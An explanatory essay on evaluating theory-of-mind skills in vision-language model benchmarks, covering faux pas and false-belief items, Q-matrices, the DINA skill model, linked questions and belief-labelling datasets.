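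Some labels name skills that combine several others by definition. Suppose a picture shows a woman looking out at pouring rain, and the text says she tells a friend, "Lovely weather." To recognize the irony, a model has to see the rain and infer that she doesn't believe what she says. It also has to infer that she wants her friend to notice this, because otherwise the remark would be a lie. Al Nazi and colleagues include this in their definition of non-literal communication, citing a 1991 study by Ellen Winner and Sue Leekam. A model that overlooks the rain will take the remark literally, and its error will count as a failure to understand irony.

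A faux pas involves the mental states of two people. In an example from *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of tests for clinical use, Kim has made her uncle an apple pie. As she brings it to him, he says that he loves pies, except apple ones. To understand the faux pas, a person has to recognize both that he doesn't know what kind of pie it is and that Kim will be hurt or disappointed.

The original psychology tests ask several questions about each story. The *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) has ten stories with a faux pas and ten control stories. *Toward workforce integration*, a study of autistic young adults, used an adult version with eight questions per story. Two check comprehension, and the other six cover whether there was a faux pas, who committed it, why it was inappropriate, what the people intended, what the speaker wrongly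 believed and how the other person felt. Each of the six gets its own score, so the results distinguish a person who misses the hurt feelings from one who misses the false belief.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, show how much information a single faux pas score can leave out. In one of their stories, Lisa visits Jill, who has just put up new curtains. Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

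GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognized that remarks like this would hurt, but when they got the key question wrong, they usually answered that the story didn't say what the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't, GPT-4 was right every time. It could apparently make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it.

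Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, outperformed people on the original faux pas questions. Further tests suggested that it was biased toward saying that people don't know things. A model with this bias gets full marks on the key question, because the correct answer is no in every faux pas story. The scores therefore gave a misleading picture of both Llama 2 and GPT-4 by making Llama 2 look better at understanding a faux pas.

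An image benchmark usually keeps only one question per faux pas, but the answer options can preserve some of the lost information. For example, a picture might show Kim looking hurt as she holds a covered pie, while the text reports her uncle's remark and says she hadn't told him what was in the pie.

| Option | What the uncle knew | How Kim feels |
|---|---|---|
| He didn't know it was an apple pie, and Kim is hurt | Right | Right |
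| He knew it was an apple pie, and Kim is hurt | Wrong | Right |
| He didn't know it was an apple pie, and Kim is amused | Right | Wrong |
| He knew it was an apple pie, and Kim is amused | Wrong | Wrong |

A record of the model's choice shows which part it got wrong.

Multi-agent questions overlap with other skills even more. If one of three wedding guests had her back turned when a gift arrived and is wrong about who brought it, a question about what each guest believes could be labelled multi-agent reasoning, perspective coordination or false belief. The label records only the task specified in GPT-4.1's prompt, which may differ from the skills the finished question requires.

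### Two models with the same score

Labelling a question with a single skill can mislead. Suppose every false-belief item in a benchmark resembles the picture in which Anne moves the marble behind Sally's back. A model has to do two things: read the sight lines to see that Sally missed the move, and keep her belief separate from reality. If it fails at either, it guesses among four options.

Model A always keeps the belief separate from reality but reads the sight lines correctly on only 60% of the items. Model B always reads the sight lines correctly but keeps the belief separate from reality on only 60%. With a 25% chance of guessing the other items correctly, both score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. Model C manages each step on about 77% of the items, independently of the other, so it manages both on about 60% and also scores about 70%.

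| What the items require | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps (the "false belief" items) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Reading sight lines only | 70% | 100% | 83% |
| Holding a belief apart from reality only | 100% | 70% | 83% |

A benchmark with only the first kind of item would score all three models as equally weak at false beliefs. This is wrong for model A, and its developer would gain nothing by training it on more stories about mistaken characters. Adding a perspective-taking score isn't enough to correct the error, because model A would score 70% under both labels and appear to have two weaknesses. The third kind of item would show that it has only one, and a builder can write such an item by stating in the text who saw what.

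The wrong answers might not identify the missing skill either. If model A fails to detect that Sally has her back turned, it will treat her as having seen the move and answer that she will look in the box. Model B will also choose the box, because it gives the object's real location instead of where Sally believes it is. Both errors look egocentric, although only model B's is about beliefs and model A's comes from misreading the picture.

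Telling models A and B apart takes few extra items. A model that gets 70% of sight-line questions right would answer all 20 correctly in a set of 20 less than once in a thousand attempts. Separating model C from the other two would take more items, since its scores differ from theirs by only 13 to 17 points. The calculation also assumes that a model succeeds whenever it can do both steps, but in the Director Task many models reported the director's view correctly and then didn't use it.

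Real models differ in which step they get wrong. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) gave language models stories along with a correct account of what each character perceived. The models still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and in most conditions the extra information barely changed their scores. In this respect they resembled model B. GPT-6 Astra was more like model A on SpatialToM's perspective-taking tasks, where most of its errors disappeared once it had a written record of the layout.

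The label "false belief" can also cover different kinds of inference. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) tested several of them separately. All the models it tested could infer a character's initial belief from what the character had seen. Many had trouble tracking the belief after the situation changed, and most had trouble predicting what a mistaken character would do. Inferring a belief from an action was hardest. When the belief was false, people got 72% of these questions right, while the models generally scored far below chance. An average over all the kinds of question would depend heavily on how many of each the benchmark included.

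### A table of tasks and levels

Al Nazi and colleagues describe their benchmark's structure with what they call a Q-matrix. In educational testing, a Q-matrix is a table with one row per item and one column per skill. Theirs has one row per task and one column per level of complexity.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state attribution | Yes | Yes | No | No |
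| False belief reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-literal communication | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social norm violations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perspective coordination | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-agent reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |

The table is a plan for generating questions. It marks each permitted pair of skill and level with a "yes", but doesn't show what an individual question requires. Two false-belief questions at level 3 fall in the same cell, even if one depends on a guest's line of sight and the other on knowing a wedding custom.

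The mix of tasks also changes from level to level, which can lower scores and make the higher levels look harder even if the level has no effect on any single task. Suppose a model scores 98% on mental state attribution, 90% on non-literal communication, 85% on perspective coordination, 80% on social norm violations, 75% on multi-agent reasoning and 70% on false beliefs at every level. If each level had equal numbers of questions for every task it permits, the model would average 98% at level 1, 84% at level 2, 81% at level 3 and 80% at level 4.

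In the real results, the change in the mix of tasks probably explains only part of the decline. Level 4 adds only multi-agent questions, which make up about a fifth of its total. The four strongest models scored at least 82% on every task, so adding these questions would lower a near-perfect level-3 score by less than 4 points. Al Nazi and colleagues report a "major decline" from level 3, to a best score of 87%. Greater complexity therefore seems to make at least some of the other tasks harder.

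Nobody can check whether this is also true of multi-agent reasoning, because all its questions are at level 4. One could estimate how much level 4 lowers scores on the other tasks and adjust the multi-agent score by that amount. But this assumes that level 4 lowers multi-agent scores by the same amount, and the benchmark has no easier multi-agent questions to test this. A builder could add some at level 2, for example by asking which of two people can see a third.

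Al Nazi and colleagues report scores by task and, separately, by level. Reporting a score for each of the 13 pairs of task and level would be an easy improvement and would need no new labels. With about 390 questions per pair, a score of 85% would have a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, ignoring that questions share images.

### Are the skills distinct?

A wrong label does more harm when the skills are less closely related. If a model were always equally good at every theory-of-mind skill, mislabelling a question would hardly matter.

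Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults a varied set of theory of mind tests. In every age group, people's scores on different tests were only weakly related. The adults' correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 students a set of tests chosen with a particular theory in mind. The strongest correlation was 0.27, between explaining non-literal remarks in stories and answering questions about what characters think others believe or want. These two tests therefore share only about 7% of their variation (0.27 squared). *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of only 0.089, across 27 samples, between the same story test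 and Reading the Mind in the Eyes.

Noisy tests make correlations look weaker than they are. Psychologists measure a test's reliability by how consistently its questions rank people, and 1 is perfect. In Montgomery and colleagues' study, the story test had a reliability of 0.48 and a short version of the eyes test had 0.31. Even if both measured the same ability, the expected correlation between them would be only √(0.48 × 0.31), or 0.39. The usual correction for unreliability raises the study's strongest correlation from 0.27 to about 0.47, which is moderate.

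Correlations can also be low when one skill depends on another. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, mention that 41% of typically developing children aged 7.5 to 11.5 solved a sarcasm task. Suppose 95% of such children pass an ordinary false-belief task, including everyone who solves the sarcasm task. The correlation between the two tasks would be only 0.19, even if understanding sarcasm required understanding false beliefs. Weak correlations are a good reason to doubt that one test can stand in for all of theory of mind, but they don't show that the skills work independently.

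Some evidence also suggests that the skills fall into groups. In a study by Montgomery and colleagues, the story test, the belief questions and the animated triangles formed one factor, which did not include the eyes test. Montgomery and colleagues also cite a study of 466 children in grades 2 to 4 in which recognizing violations of social norms was separate from general social reasoning. This is another reason to score questions about norms separately.

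In language models, the skills appear to be more closely connected. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 open text models, average scores on the two correlated at 0.68. This figure isn't comparable with those for students, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and larger models tend to be better at both. But after accounting for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did.

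The team then tested whether theory of mind and pragmatics rely on some of the same units within 20 of the models. They compared each unit's activity on questions that require theory of mind with its activity on similar questions that don't, such as one about an outdated bus schedule. They then set the output of the units with the clearest differences, at most 1% of the total, to zero. Accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics fell more than when they switched off an equal number of units with the smallest differences.

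Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. General language scores did not clearly fall, but the team couldn't show that pragmatics scores fell more. The units they found using questions about communicative intent, which should be closest to pragmatics, didn't have the predicted effect. Switching off some of the theory-of-mind units also did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the things in a text and how they change. The units these tasks share may therefore partly support a general ability to follow a story. If so, a model that loses track of the marble will make errors under several labels, and a table of scores by skill will show one underlying problem as several separate weaknesses.

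Adding the skill labels, which were ATOMS categories, helped predict how well a model would do on a set of theory-of-mind questions, and the percepts category helped most. However, the researchers assigned some of the labels themselves, and they warn that ambiguous tests may have made these labels noisy.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should work out how a capability relates to simpler tasks and to other capabilities before they write the test. They can then check whether the scores relate as expected. This is easier with models than with people, because it is simple to run the same model on many tests. For example, a builder could predict that models with poor sight-line scores will do badly on false-belief pictures but normally on stories that state who saw what. If the prediction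 fails, the labels or the theory behind them need revising.

### Why single labels are still useful

Single labels make results easy to read because every question counts once and the category scores combine into the total. If a false-belief question also counted toward perspective-taking, one misread picture would lower both scores, and readers could mistake this for two separate problems.

Annotators can also agree more easily on one label than on several. Suppose two people independently decide whether a question requires each of six skills, and agree 95% of the time on each. They would agree on the complete set for 74% of questions (0.95⁶). Al Nazi and colleagues' two raters agreed on whether the level was correct for 99.8% of a sample of 533 questions, with a kappa of 0.67. If these were yes-or-no judgments, the figures are consistent with both raters accepting the level of 531 questions,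 both rejecting one and disagreeing about one.

Such agreement is less impressive if the raters could see the level already assigned to the question. The paper also doesn't list the task label among the things they rated. Two senior researchers had earlier checked that questions matched their intended task and level, but there is no published figure for how often independent annotators would choose the same task.

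Single labels also keep enough questions under each skill to give a fairly precise score. CulturalToM-VQA has roughly 1,180 false-belief questions. Sorting them by which of the other five skills they also require would create up to 32 groups, averaging 37 questions each. The standard deviation of a 75% score would then rise from about 1.3 points to about 7. But a builder doesn't have to report every combination. A small set of extra questions about sight lines was enough to tell model A from model B.

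A single label works best as the name of a type of question. "The model answered 70% of the false-belief questions correctly" is accurate for models A, B and C, but "the model has weak false-belief reasoning" is wrong for model A. The first statement is enough to compare models on such questions, but someone who wants to fix a model needs to know which step failed.

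## Recording several skills per question

To find out which step a model gets wrong, a benchmark builder needs a record of every skill each question requires. Educational testers keep this record in a Q-matrix, a table of questions against skills, which Kikumi Tatsuoka proposed in 1983. Each cell contains 1 if the question requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't.

### A Q-matrix for one scene

In one CoMMET story, for example, a boy asks his grandfather for the biggest apple and gets the medium one, because leaves hide the biggest. Suppose the biggest apple is red, the medium one yellow and the smallest green. According to the text, the grandfather thinks he has seen every apple on the tree.

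| Question | Correct answer | Reading the picture | Sight lines | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which apple is the biggest? | Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Which apple can't the grandfather see? | Red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Which apple does the grandfather think is the biggest? | Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. The same question without the picture. The text gives the sizes and says that leaves hide the red apple from him. | Yellow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
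| 5. What was the grandfather trying to do when he picked the yellow apple? | Give the boy the biggest apple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Sight lines" means working out what someone can see, and "belief" means distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. If each question had only one label, questions 3 and 4 would both count as false-belief questions, although only question 3 requires sight lines.

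A useful rule is to mark a skill only if someone without it would have to guess. By this rule, the last row is doubtful, because a model could answer question 5 from the boy's request alone. A grandfather who hears such a request is probably trying to fulfil it. If a no-image control confirms this, the builder should remove the marks for picture reading and sight lines or rewrite the question.

### The DINA model

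Turning answers into skill scores also requires a rule for how skills produce answers. One of the simplest is the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), which Junker and Sijtsma (2001) describe in detail in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*. It assumes that having only some of the skills an item requires is no better than having none.

The symbols are:

- *i* is a test taker (here, a vision-language model), *j* an item and *k* a skill.
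- Xᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* answers item *j* correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- Qⱼₖ is the entry in the Q-matrix: 1 if item *j* requires skill *k*, and 0 otherwise.
- αᵢₖ is 1 if model *i* has skill *k*, and 0 otherwise.
- ξᵢⱼ is the product of αᵢₖ over all the skills that item *j* requires. It is 1 if the model has all of them, and 0 if it lacks any.
- sⱼ is the slip, the probability of a wrong answer from a model that has all the required skills.
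- gⱼ is the guessing probability, the probability of a correct answer from a model that lacks at least one.

The probability of a correct answer is then

P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 − sⱼ if ξᵢⱼ = 1, and gⱼ if ξᵢⱼ = 0

Suppose every model can read the picture, so that only sight lines and belief matter. With a slip of 0.05 and a guessing probability of 0.25, the model predicts these accuracies:

| Skills the model has | Needs both (question 3) | Needs sight lines only (question 2) | Needs belief only (question 4) |
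|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sight lines only | 25% | 95% | 25% |
| Belief only | 25% | 25% | 95% |
| Neither | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model with only the belief skill and a model with neither skill both score 25% on questions 2 and 3, so adding more questions like these cannot distinguish them. Question 4, the text-only twin, can distinguish them because it requires only the belief skill.

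A wrong answer to a twin is more informative than a correct one. A model without the belief skill is 15 times as likely to answer wrongly as a model with it (75% against 5%), while a model with the skill is only 3.8 times as likely to answer correctly as one without it (95% against 25%). With five twins and a pass mark of four, the test would misclassify about 2% of models of each kind.

Junker and Sijtsma warn against taking the names "slip" and "guess" literally. Test takers can also give unexpected answers because the question is poorly worded, the Q-matrix is wrong or they used a different strategy. An item with an unusually high slip or guessing probability therefore needs review.

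### Which items a skill model needs

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved what a Q-matrix needs so that enough data can settle all of DINA's unknowns:

1. Each skill has at least one item that requires only that skill.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two columns of the remaining matrix are identical.

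For two skills, the smallest test that meets these conditions has five items: two that need only sight lines, two that need only belief, and one that needs both.

A larger test can still leave the estimates ambiguous. In one of Gu and Xu's examples, one item needs only the first skill, one needs only the second and eight need both, which violates the third condition. They simulated 100,000 test takers and found two sets of estimates that fit the answers equally well. The guessing probabilities for the two single-skill items were both 20% in one set, but 32% and 5% in the other. Fixing these probabilities at 25% in advance would remove the ambiguity in this example, but a model that can rule out some distractors will guess correctly more than 25% of the time.

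The five apple questions don't meet the conditions either. None requires sight lines alone or intention alone, and only one requires intention at all. But the conditions apply to the whole benchmark, so the missing questions can come from other scenes. A question that requires only sight lines could consist of a written description of where the grandfather, the leaves and the apples are, followed by "Which apple can't he see?"

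### Skill models fitted to AI benchmarks

Researchers have recently fitted skill models to several text benchmarks, and their results show the method's practical limits. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) identifies building the Q-matrix by hand, not the statistics, as the main obstacle to using such models at scale. Annotators also have to agree on the skills. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) notes that experts often overlook skills that have become automatic for them. For example, an annotator who follows sight lines without effort could easily forget to record that skill.

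Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, had three people with training in finance write three questions for each of 70 accounting concepts, and tested 30 models on the resulting 210 questions. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which concept each question tested (0.937, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was probably easier to reach because they wrote each question with one concept in mind, so it is likely to be lower for existing questions about photographs.

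A language model can list the skills instead. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills that each of 9,523 questions requires. It listed an average of 2.9 skills per question, and the team merged the skills from all the questions into 100 broader ones. They used the full lists because one main skill per question gave their statistical model too little information. Three human annotators checked 780 of the assigned skills and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. They judged only assigned skills, so this doesn't show how many GPT-4o-mini missed.

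The team estimated skills from the answers of 3,811 models. When they repeated the estimation from different random starting points, the skill scores correlated at 0.96. The correlation was about zero for a comparison method without a Q-matrix (a table of which skills each question requires), because that method's dimensions were not assigned to particular skills.

Researchers can also use the models' answers to correct the Q-matrix. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied DINA to 2,765 models and 903 difficult mathematics questions. They first assigned each question one of 28 skills by grouping questions with similar text, then used the models' answers to add or replace skills. For example, one question about the distance from a point to a curve started with the skill "range of functions" and gained "solve equations",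 which the solution requires.

Models credited with all the required skills still got only about half of the questions right, so the 28 skills leave out much of what made the questions hard. The models' average skill score also correlated at 0.96 with their plain accuracy. A skill model therefore adds little to an overall ranking of models, but it is useful for its separate skill scores.

Liu and colleagues' simulations show how much data this takes. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, 3,000 models and fairly noisy answers, their method correctly identified the skills required by practically every item, but the complete skill profile of only 61% of the models. Doubling the number of items raised this to 94%. Adding items helps to diagnose each model, while adding models mainly helps to correct the Q-matrix.

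Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models, far too few to estimate a slip and a guessing probability for each question. With so few models, a test builder can fix both probabilities in advance and assume the Q-matrix is correct. The builder then has to estimate only a handful of skills for each model, using that model's answers to thousands of questions.

### When a skill is only partly present

DINA treats a skill as either present or absent, but many models can use a skill only some of the time. Model A from the previous section, for example, got 70% of the sight-line questions right. With a slip probability of 0.05 and a guessing probability of 0.25, a score of about 67% is equally likely whether or not a model has the skill. Given enough single-skill questions, DINA would therefore classify model A as having the sight-line skill and a model that scored 65% as lacking it.

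Arda and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each model a score between 0 and 1 on every skill. But continuous scores can reflect model size instead of skill. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that this can happen to the dominant ability when researchers extract abilities from many models' benchmark results. Kearns estimates the effect of size separately, which makes the remaining abilities easier to interpret. Without such a correction, a builder should at least check whether the skill scores differ between models of similar size.

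### Linked questions

Linked questions can show where a model fails without statistical modeling. The first three apple questions each add one step: finding the biggest apple, working out that the grandfather can't see it, and inferring what he believes. Suppose a model is tested on 100 such scenes and gets 98% of the first questions right, 70% of the second, 69% of the third, and 96% of the text-only versions. Its main problem is then working out what the grandfather can see in the image.

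A model's answers should also be consistent with each other. If it answers that the grandfather can see every apple but that he thinks the yellow one is the biggest, it probably guessed or used a shortcut. Al Nazi and colleagues mention a similar finding from FANToM, a 2023 benchmark about conversations in which some participants miss information. Models did well on some types of question but failed others that needed the same reasoning, which FANToM's developers called "illusory" theory of mind.

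A builder can also give the model the answer to one step and test the next, as Guo and colleagues describe for SimpleToM, a text benchmark. GPT-4o was much better at saying what a character was aware of than at predicting what the character would do. Its predictions improved when the prompt included the awareness question and its answer. This suggests that some errors came from not using the character's awareness to make the prediction.

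Earlier questions can also change how a model interprets later ones, as they did in the Director Task. Guo and colleagues recommend running the final question with and without the earlier one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The main score should come from the version without the earlier question.

### Credit only for a complete set

All-or-nothing scoring, which CoMMET uses for its stories, is older than AI benchmarks. Junker and Sijtsma used data from 417 children who had to reason that if A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. A child passed a task only by answering all its questions correctly and explaining the right strategy. On two of the tasks with disks, no child passed, apparently because the disks were easy to compare by eye.

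A set score is strict, but it doesn't show which skill a model lacks. With the same slip and guessing probability as before, a model with all four skills would get all five apple questions right 77% of the time. A model that lacked only intention would do so 20% of the time, and one that lacked only belief about 1% of the time. Lacking belief lowers the score more mainly because three questions require belief and only one requires intention. Builders should publish the accuracy on each question next to the set score.

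### Labelling the beliefs in a story

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, label the beliefs in a story instead of the skills a question requires. Their benchmark has 895 short stories from ToMBench with 22,343 statements, about 25 per story. Each has seven labels:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| Order | Whether the statement is a plain fact, a belief, or a belief about someone else's belief |
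| Truth status | Whether it is true, false or unknown |
| Knowledge access | Whether the information is private, shared or public |
| Representation | Whether the story states the belief or only implies it |
| Content type | What it is about, such as a location, an emotion or an intention |
| Mental source | How the person acquired it, for example by seeing, remembering or hearing about it |
| Context | Whether a special condition applies, such as deception |

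The grandfather's belief that the yellow apple is the biggest would be a false first-order belief acquired by looking. A builder could use such labels to draft a Q-matrix, because a question about a belief acquired by looking will often require reasoning about sight lines.

About a third of the 22,343 statements are plain facts about the story, and the remaining 15,000 or so are beliefs. Models first listed the statements themselves, then labelled the ones in the reference list. The best model at listing them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary statements. The best model at labelling was right 86% of the time. Knowledge access was one of the hardest labels, with accuracies of 56–75%.

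Listing beliefs and answering questions turned out to be different abilities. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but ninth on ToMBench's questions about the same stories. Some models also answered every question about a story correctly while attributing knowledge of an event to a character who had been absent. A score based only on final answers would not reveal this error.

The listing scores depend heavily on the reference and the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference for the benchmark's 895 stories, while people annotated only 21 separate stories. On those 21, Claude scored 72.9, although its labels were 94% correct. GPT-5 judged whether a model's statements matched the reference. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B raised the models' scores by 14 to 19 points but hardly changed their order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

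The method also takes a lot of work. The team spent more than 1,000 hours designing the labels and annotating and checking the human examples. Some labels carry little information. The answer for the "context" label is "neutral" 92% of the time, so a model can score well on it by always choosing "neutral".

### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds a label for what a question requires the model to do with a mental state. "Which apple does the grandfather think is the biggest?" requires the model to attribute a belief, while "Which apple will he pick?" requires it to apply that belief to predict his behavior. The second question would count toward both the belief score and the application score, but only once toward the benchmark total, so that questions with several labels don't inflate it.

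The team tested twelve models on 11,117 text questions from nine existing benchmarks. Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text, came first or second in all six skill groups. Its lowest scores were on beliefs and application. Because these two groups overlap and contain different questions, comparing their averages doesn't show whether a model can attribute a belief but fails to apply it. Pairs of questions about the same scene, such as the two about the grandfather, would test this better. The labels for the ToMBench questions also came from an AI-assisted review, without an independent human check.

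Chung and colleagues also asked models to choose from all possible pairs of answer and reason. Llama 3.1 8B got both right 36% of the time. Another 13% of the time, it chose the right answer with a wrong reason, which answer-only scoring would have counted as correct. But including reasons can change which answer a model chooses. On questions Jev had earlier answered correctly, its accuracy was 96% without reasons and 25% when each option came with another option's reason. A builder who adds reasons should therefore also run the questions without them.

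*Belief Without Behavior* tests whether models can act on mental states in a game. Two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. Only one agent knows which one, and it must either help the other agent find the reward or hinder the search. They have ten rounds to communicate through movement, gaze and facial expression, and they can also talk in three of those rounds. The searching agent then gets whichever box it came closer to.

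The prompt tells the informed agent either to consider what the searcher believes or to act only on its own preferences. When the agents compete, an informed agent that ignores the searcher's beliefs should walk straight to the reward and reveal its location, while one that considers them should lead the searcher to the empty box. The two kinds of relationship and two kinds of instruction make four conditions, and each model played 50 games in each.

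None of the eleven vision-language models reliably produced the expected pattern. Most failed to send clear signals with movement and gaze. InternVL3.5-14B sent clear signals when the agents cooperated, but the searcher's choices were almost unrelated to those signals. Other models mostly chose the same box regardless of the signals. Only the team's system, which has a separate component for tracking beliefs, succeeded in all four conditions.

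These results are weak evidence about leading models, because the team tested only open models with at most 15 billion parameters. They also had no human players for comparison. The game scores only signals and choices, so a failure doesn't show whether a model understood the searcher's belief but didn't use it. To find that out, a builder would have to ask about the belief in a separate run of the same scene.

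### Choosing a method for the budget

The best choice depends on how much annotation a builder can afford and how many models there are to test. The estimates below assume that each new question costs $3.75, as in MoMentS, and that each annotator takes one minute to mark the skills for an existing question.

| Available resources | Suitable method | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| About $75 | 20 text-only twins for false-belief pictures | Whether a model can handle the belief when it doesn't need the picture |
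| About $750 | A sight-line question and a text-only twin for each of 100 pictures | Which step causes most of the errors |
| About 170 hours of annotation | A Q-matrix for 5,095 questions by two annotators, with fixed slip and guessing probabilities | A skill profile for each model, if the annotators agree |
| A Q-matrix and answers from hundreds of models or more | A skill model that estimates these probabilities and corrects the Q-matrix | Which items don't fit their labels |
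| More than 1,000 hours | Labels for every belief in a story | Whether a model keeps track of beliefs that no question asks about |

Scoring complete sets takes almost no extra work once the linked questions exist. A game needs a simulator as well as questions, so it is worth building mainly for models that will have to act among people or other agents.

For most image benchmarks, linked questions are the best starting point. They work with a single model and don't require annotators to agree on a long list of skills. They also supply the single-skill items that a Q-matrix would need later. A builder who starts with the Q-matrix may mark thousands of questions before discovering that none of them requires only reasoning about belief.
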